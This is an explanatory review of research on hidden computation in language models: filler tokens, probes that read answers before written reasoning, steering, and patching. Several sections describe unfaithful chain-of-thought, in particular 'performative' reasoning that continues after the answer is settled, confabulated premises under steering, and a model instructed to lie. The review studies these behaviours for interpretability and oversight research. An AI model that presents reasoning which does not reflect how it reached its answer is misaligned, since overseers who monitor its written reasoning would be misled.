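The addition takes seven operations, and a single position could do only three of them. With four positions, the network finishes in time. Extra positions don't help with the chain, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Written reasoning does help, because if the model writes "105", it processes that token from the first layer and needs one more step to find dubnium.

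A real model can perform many operations in parallel at a single position, so the example exaggerates the shortage of room, but the limit on sequential steps is exact. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, estimate that $M$ tokens of written reasoning in a model with $L$ layers allow roughly $M \times L$ sequential operations. With $M$ pause tokens instead, the limit stays at $L$.

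Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that idealised transformers with enough filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if they are wide enough. Solving problems outside this class requires more depth, which can come from running the same layers repeatedly.

Filler also helps because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so those after the question can use all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that filler lets such a model imitate one whose tokens can all attend to each other. Their construction uses one filler token per input token per layer, so the 12 tokens up to the question mark would need 12 × 32 = 384 filler tokens across 32 layers. A more efficient construction might need fewer, but the proof gives no reason to expect much from five template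 tokens.

### Early models had to learn to use filler

Goyal and colleagues trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on sequences in which pause tokens, inserted at random positions, made up 10% of the text. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question, and ignored the models' output until the last pause token.

The larger model beat one trained without pauses on eight of the nine tasks. The gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, which tests question answering from a passage, but only one point on grade-school mathematics, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When only the fine-tuning included pauses, the gains were smaller and less common, and some scores fell. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to an ordinary model's input had no effect.

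Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a problem that suits parallel computation. Given a list of numbers, the model had to determine whether any three add up to zero if you sum each digit position separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The model can add one pair of numbers at each placeholder dot, and a later layer can check whether any other number brings that pair's total to zero.

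On lists of 12 three-digit entries, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters scored 100% with filler dots and 66%, close to chance, without them. A second task involved undoing a scrambling step and then matching pairs. Repeating the scrambled list with dots between its entries as filler raised the best score from 78.7% to 93.6%.

The benefit depended on how the model was trained. In the first task, half of the training examples had dots, and the other half wrote out all the pair sums, which showed the model a method it could carry out in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, the model did no better than it did without dots. It also didn't learn to use the dots from written solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones. Chat models of the time hadn't been trained to use filler tokens, and Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found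 no benefit in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

### Gains in recent chat models

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt repeated the test on newer models (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). After seeing ten solved examples, the models had to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, without written reasoning. The filler was a count from 1 to 300. Greenblatt also tried stating the problem five times.

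| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

The gains were larger on generated arithmetic problems, where counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helps with any other part of solving them.

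Repeating the prompt is a less direct test of whether extra tokens give a model room to compute than adding filler is, because repetition also changes what the tokens can attend to. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) points out that every token in the second copy can attend to the whole question. Repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none, but this could happen even if models gained nothing from tokens without content.

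#### Chains of facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), filler tokens also helped models answer questions that require linking several facts. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-fact questions and from 18% to 34% on three-fact questions. Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% with two facts, but only from 5% to 7% with three. No model did much better than chance with four.

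A chain of two or three facts may need fewer layers than a large model has, so these gains may not conflict with the limit on sequential steps. Extra positions could make each lookup more reliable without lengthening the chain. In a further test that supports this explanation, Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the question. Opus 4.5 then answered more than 75% of the four-step questions correctly, so the number of layers was not what made most of those questions impossible. Models were also better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, as the three-layer example would suggest.

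#### Differences between models and fillers

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens long, as placeholder text. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 made no significant gain on either.

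The largest reported gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of responses despite instructions not to, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses. The remaining responses were probably to easier problems.

The choice of filler can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Using a list of animal names as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. A drop in accuracy after adding tokens therefore doesn't show that they interfered with a calculation.

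*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models can also benefit, with gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. In its results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed well above its normal score even with 256 added padding tokens. But multiple-choice scores are sensitive to format, so this is weaker evidence of extra computation than a gain on multiplication.

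### Whether the gain comes from computation

A model might do better with filler simply because the prompt suggests that the question is hard. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the instructions:

| Instructions | Filler present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Filler will give the model extra space | Yes | 51.1% |
| No explanation | Yes | 50.4% |
| The extra tokens are "distractor tokens" | Yes | 51.1% |
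| Filler will give the model extra space | No | 45.8% |

The score without filler or any mention of it was 45.2%, so the tokens produced the gain, not the promise of more room.

Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication when the word "pause" was repeated after the question, but 1.6 points when the same words came before it. A model can't work on a question at positions before the question appears, so the difference suggests that it does so at the filler positions afterward.

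However, better answers with filler are not enough to show that the model computes anything at the filler tokens. In another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, on multiplication without solved examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's score from 57.3% to 60.9%. The score was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it. The filler positions then had no access to the numbers, so they can't have helped to multiply them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler can also help by changing how the model distributes its attention or where the answer falls in the sequence.

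#### Intermediate results at the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Both did better with filler tokens on four kinds of task. The biggest gain was on small systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

One task was to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. When DeepSeek V3 was given ten dots, the logit lens showed the first number mostly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. This resembles the addition in the three-layer example, with lookups at separate positions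 and a final step that combines the results.

Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depends on what the KV cache stores at the dots. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied those cache entries from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the entries came from rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions. It became the model's answer in 13% of cases.

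The effect also depended on which dots they replaced. In the task with two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the lens often showed the first number had 93% of the effect of copying all the dots. Copying the other 41 positions had about a sixth of the effect. The dots therefore pass on specific numbers that influence the answer, which the ablations of template tokens could not establish. But the model usually didn't switch to the other answer, so it must also get information in other ways, presumably including directly from the question.

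### From hundreds of filler tokens to five template tokens

These experiments show that a model can do useful computation at positions whose visible tokens are unrelated to the question, but not that it does so at the template tokens. Most of the gains came from adding dozens or hundreds of tokens, and the chat models already had their usual template tokens in the runs without filler.

Template tokens could give a model room to compute even though there are few of them. When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add a given number to one fact, the fact was often readable with as few as five filler items. Template tokens also have an advantage over dots because they come before every response in instruction tuning. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that such training helps a model learn to use these positions.

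Whether placeholder tokens help also depends on the task. Naming Australia's capital takes a single lookup, so extra tokens would probably make no difference. A model told to lie must also choose another city. Extra tokens can't give it more time for those two steps, but they could let it retrieve several possible cities at once.

Repeating Huan and colleagues' experiment with filler tokens added could help explain why their ablations stopped the model from lying. A researcher could add ten dots after the question, check that the dots have some effect on lying, and then disable the MLPs at the template tokens again. If the model now kept lying, the template tokens would matter mainly as extra room to compute, which the dots can also provide. If it still told the truth, as in the original ablations, the template tokens would more likely have a specific role, such as marking where the assistant's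 turn begins.

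## What is settled before a long answer or written reasoning

A candidate answer at the last template token is more informative when the response doesn't begin with it. If a model is about to write "The capital is Canberra", finding "Canberra" at position 17 would show that it had the answer before the commitment step. The candidate can also appear much later in the response. A story may introduce its main character in the tenth sentence, and a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before it answers.

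Probes can predict much about a long answer or written reasoning before the model begins writing, including the answers to simple yes-or-no questions. On harder questions, the model mostly forms its answer during the reasoning.

### Predicting properties of the whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six properties of a response from the state that produces its first token, which in a chat prompt is the state at the last template token. They tested four instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with the matching base models. Their probes were small neural networks, which can detect more complex patterns than linear probes.

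| Task | What the probe predicts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an ordinary request | Length in tokens | No correlation |
| Solve a mathematics problem | Number of reasoning steps | No correlation |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals | 25% |
| Explain, then answer a multiple-choice question | Which of five options | 20% |
| Analyse, then answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Whether the answer is right | 50% |
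| Discuss a statement, then take a position on it | Whether the position fits the facts | 50% |

The probes beat random guessing on all six tasks. For length and number of steps, the table below gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, first on the dataset used for training and then on a different one:

| Property | Models | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
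| Length | Instruct | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Length | Base | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Reasoning steps | Instruct | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the planning of both length and the number of steps. Their figures support this for length but barely for the number of steps, where base models did about as well as fine-tuned ones.

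They also asked the models, in separate runs, to estimate the length of their own response or name the animal they would choose. Base models did no better than chance, and instruct models did slightly better than chance but far worse than the probes. The probes' higher accuracy doesn't establish that the models had planned anything, because a probe could predict length by detecting the kind of request. A request for an essay, for example, usually gets a longer response than a request for a date. A predictor that saw only the prompt's text would be a more useful baseline.

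Dong and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. If a model answers yes or no in French or English, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language. So they told models to explain before answering, and discarded responses that named the animal in the first two words.

Their appendix also reports that, to get more data, they cut responses off at random points before the answer and recorded the states there. They describe the label for reasoning problems as the number of steps remaining. If the main scores include these examples, some of the probes' success comes from states partway through a response.

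The probes for the animal and for correctness were less accurate in the middle of a response than near its beginning and end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model starts with an overall plan and then concentrates on local wording. It is also possible that the states in the middle don't need their own copy of the plan, because attention can retrieve it from the last template token.

#### A planned rhyme

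Dong and colleagues did not change any internal states, so their results don't show whether the response depends on what the probes detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides causal evidence from a rhyming couplet. When the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for the planned rhyme "fight" with the one for "light", earlier words in the line changed.

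The model writes those words before it reaches the rhyme, so the representation of the last word must have influenced them. But the swap could have made words related to light more likely even if the model wasn't planning its rhyme. Neel Nanda's team failed to reproduce the paper's poetry results on Qwen 3.6 27B. The plan for a rhyme may also form during the response, so this kind of test doesn't show that the template tokens contain it.

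### Predicting success without predicting the answer

One property that Dong and colleagues studied is whether the model's eventual answer is correct, which they call "answer confidence". If a state represents only that a question is difficult, a probe can still use it to predict that the answer will be wrong before the model has evaluated any option.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks, and the model solved 40% of them on its first attempt. A linear probe on the model's hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which attempts would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.881 on tasks held out from the probe's training.

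Some of that could come from the length of the prompt, which predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657 by itself. Di Cicco therefore fitted a straight line relating each number in the state to the prompt's length, and subtracted the line's prediction:

$$\tilde{h}_k = h_k - (a_k + b_k n)$$

Here $h_k$ is the $k$-th number in the state, $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ define the line. If the line gives 3 for a 300-token prompt and the actual number is 3.5, the probe receives only the difference, 0.5. After this correction, the AUROC was still 0.842. More flexible models that used only prompt length did no better than the simple one, so length explains little of the probe's success.

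Length is only one sign of difficulty, though. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a probe that detected hard problems would do well even if the state contained nothing about the solution. Di Cicco also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so some attempts may have failed because they were cut off. A probe that could predict length, like those of Dong and colleagues, might predict these failures too. The study is good evidence that a model's states contain information about its chances of success before it writes any code, but it doesn't show that the model has already worked out the code.

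### Yes-or-no answers before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer itself. They tested five instruct models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Does a statement follow from a description of how some objects are ordered?
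- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible?

Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The models then wrote out their reasoning (a chain of thought) and chose between options A and B. Cox and colleagues varied which letter meant "yes", so a preference for one letter could not reveal whether the answer was yes or no.

They trained probes on the state at the final colon. This colon is ordinary text and not a template token, but like position 17 in the Australia prompt, it is the last token before the model's own output. Each probe is the difference between two averages:

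$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average state before responses that ended in "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ is the average before those that ended in "no". The more closely a new state points in the direction of $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The table shows the AUROC on 500 new questions per task, using the best layer for each model and task:

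| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90% but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. This is consistent with the models working out the deduction answers mainly while reasoning.

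Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the questions about anachronisms right, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly. The probe must therefore have detected something closer to the model's own judgement than to the truth. A probe that detected only the truth could predict the answers of a highly accurate model, but it would have missed this model's many mistakes.

Cox and colleagues don't think the models have a dedicated feature for "my answer is yes". When they applied the unembedding to the probe directions, the top words included general concepts related to the answer, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A probe can predict the answer to an anachronism question from a state that marks the sentence as impossible.

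#### Removing the reasoning

For each model and task, the researchers also took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and had the model finish the answer. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sport task, at 52%.

Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the models usually form their answers before reasoning. But the ellipsis was followed by the words "So the best answer is:", and a model can also compute an answer at those tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the models could often reach the same answer without their reasoning, but not that they had formed it before reasoning.

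#### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe directions affect the answer by using them to steer the model toward "yes" or "no" throughout the response. For comparison, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to $w$. The probe directions changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

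At high strengths, steering along the random directions tended to change about half of the answers, as expected if the disturbance makes the model choose randomly between two options. Strong steering also produced more responses without a usable answer.

The steering began after the colon and continued through the final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly toward writing "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop the steering before the answer. Their result shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the state at the colon normally determines it.

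#### Invented premises and unsupported conclusions

When steering led to a wrong answer, the written reasoning often contained an error that supported it. In one example, Gemma or Qwen would normally have said that a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was implausible. Under steering, the model described him as a basketball player in its reasoning and changed its answer to "yes". Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow, which they call non-entailment. In one response, the model correctly said that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

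Another language model classified the responses. In a random sample of 200 that Cox and colleagues used to check its consistency, the first round gave these counts:

| Premises | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All true | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one false | Confabulation: 47 | Both errors: 108 |

More than half of the responses had both errors, and this combination became more common as the steering grew stronger. A second round gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

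Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, is evidence against the idea that steering changes the answer only by changing the reasoning. This is reasonable, but steering was still active when the model wrote its answer, so the answer may have changed only at that point. In confabulation, the false premise may have led the model to the wrong answer. Neither failure shows that the model had settled on the answer before it began to reason, and the counts of these failures don't measure how often unsteered models make the same errors.

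The results were weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower than the instruct models' on the other tasks. Steering had almost no more effect than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write.

### Easy and hard questions

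Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found the same dependence on difficulty in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tried to predict each model's final choice among four options at many points in its reasoning, in three ways:

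- A probe read the model's states up to that point.
- In "forced answering", they interrupted the model and made it choose immediately.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and said which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering often gave the model's final answer from the start, well before the monitor could identify it from the text. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

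They measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% during the reasoning and the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%, the gains are 0.2 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.6. If both rise from 25% to 100%, the difference is zero. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and still 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

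Model size had a similar effect. On MMLU-Redux, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had a readable answer much earlier than a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had one at about the same time as one another.

The probe could combine information from every state up to the point being tested, so these results don't place the answer at a particular token. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, reports that this kind of probe was right 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions. Linear probes that read a single token's state were never right more than 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

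This is consistent with the results of Cox and colleagues, whose single-token probes always read the same position and handled one kind of question at a time. Boppana and colleagues needed a probe that worked anywhere in a long text and on many subjects. Forced answering has a different limitation. The added prompt gives the model a few more tokens at which to compute an answer, so the method shows that the model could answer at once, which doesn't necessarily mean it already had an answer.

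### Moving states from reasoning into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to find out what hidden states contain during reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each question from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then took the state at one token of the reasoning and inserted it at the last token of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer.

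Llama solved 85% of the problems with written reasoning and 9% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, including some where the written reasoning had failed, at least one patch made the direct-answer run give the correct answer. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers made nearly 3,000 attempts per problem, testing around 180 tokens of reasoning at every second layer. In a typical middle or late layer, about 30% of patches succeeded.

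In many successful patched runs, the model wrote out its reasoning again rather than taking a finished answer from the patch, even though the prompt asked for only the answer. Runs with full reasoning were correct 62.5% of the time. Those that gave only a final answer were correct 10.8% of the time, barely above Llama's normal score without reasoning. States from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than states from the last quarter (34% versus 22%). If the patches mainly transferred finished answers, the later states should have worked better, since the model had done more of the calculation by then.

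As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states in successful patches with random vectors of the same length. About 21% of the altered patches still led to the correct answer. The original states clearly carried useful information, but some patches may have worked just by disrupting the instruction to answer immediately.

#### A direction for each question

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) extended this work to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, yes-or-no questions and film recommendations. They patched states from three late layers into the direct-answer run and sorted them by whether the run then gave the correct answer. On average, 17% of the states led to correct answers in Llama and 28% in Qwen. A linear probe could distinguish these states from the others, with an average AUROC of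 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen.

They then built a direction for each question from its own states:

$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the average of the successful states and $c^{-}$ the average of the failed ones. In the direct-answer run, they turned the state at the last template token to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model continue. The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks and the average number of tokens the model wrote:

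| Method | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct answer, the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Direct answer, average of the failed states | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Direct answer, one direction for the whole task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

A single change at the last template token can therefore have a large effect on a response many tokens long. But the 85% doesn't mean that Llama already had the correct answer there for 85% of the questions, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the model's full reasoning and the answer key to decide which states counted as successful when they built each direction. On a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model to say "yes" counts as successful.

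The low scores with failed states are consistent with this explanation. Several tasks have only two possible answers, so an average of 9% is well below chance. The directions built from failed states may have pushed the model toward particular wrong answers, though some of its outputs may have been unusable.

The directions that raised accuracy worked differently depending on the task. On true-or-false logic expressions, Llama wrote 3 tokens on average, and the direction may have supplied the answer almost directly. On GSM8K it wrote 39, usually a short calculation. In one case, the model's normal direct answer was 121, but with the direction it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71".

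Averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, but the predicted directions did not raise accuracy either. The useful part of the direction therefore seems to have come from the reasoning and the answer key, and there is little sign that it was already available in the model's states for the prompt.

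### When reasoning overturns the first guess

A probe that predicts "yes" before the reasoning may have detected a decision or only a first guess. The difference matters most when the reasoning supports the opposite answer. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python code would output. The probe favoured option B from the start, and its confidence reached about 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, not Python 2, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed to another option.

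Boppana and colleagues don't report how often this happened overall. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout the reasoning in 215 of 522 responses (41%). The other 59% include some responses in which the probe favoured the right option throughout but with less confidence, so not all of them were changes of answer. Steps showing reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation were about half as common in the consistently confident responses as in the rest. On GPQA-Diamond, the earliest forced answers matched the final choice about as often as chance, so with four options, roughly three-quarters differed from it. Many of these were probably guesses rather than firm early answers.

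Accuracy with and without reasoning gives another estimate. If reasoning raises a model's score from 9% to 85%, at least 76% of its answers must differ between the two conditions. The true share can be higher, because some answers may change from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. The figures below come from Cox and colleagues for Gemma and from Mehrafarin and Konstas for Llama:

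| Model and task | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Minimum share of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 9% | 85% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film recommendations | 63% | 53% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B, social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 1.2% |

A direct answer only roughly indicates what the model would have favoured just before reasoning, because the two conditions use different prompts. Still, the pattern matches the probe results. A model has little chance of settling the answer to a long calculation early, because the calculation can require more sequential steps than the model has layers. Written reasoning makes those extra steps possible, but filler tokens do not. Judgements that need no calculation change much less with reasoning. As the film task shows, reasoning can also replace a correct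 first answer with a wrong one.

Even a highly predictable answer can change. In another experiment, Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a version with a small error that implied the opposite answer. The probes had predicted final answers almost perfectly on both anachronisms and social acceptability. With the altered reasoning, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% on social acceptability. The models normally kept their early answers on both tasks, but on anachronisms this was largely because their own reasoning supported those answers.
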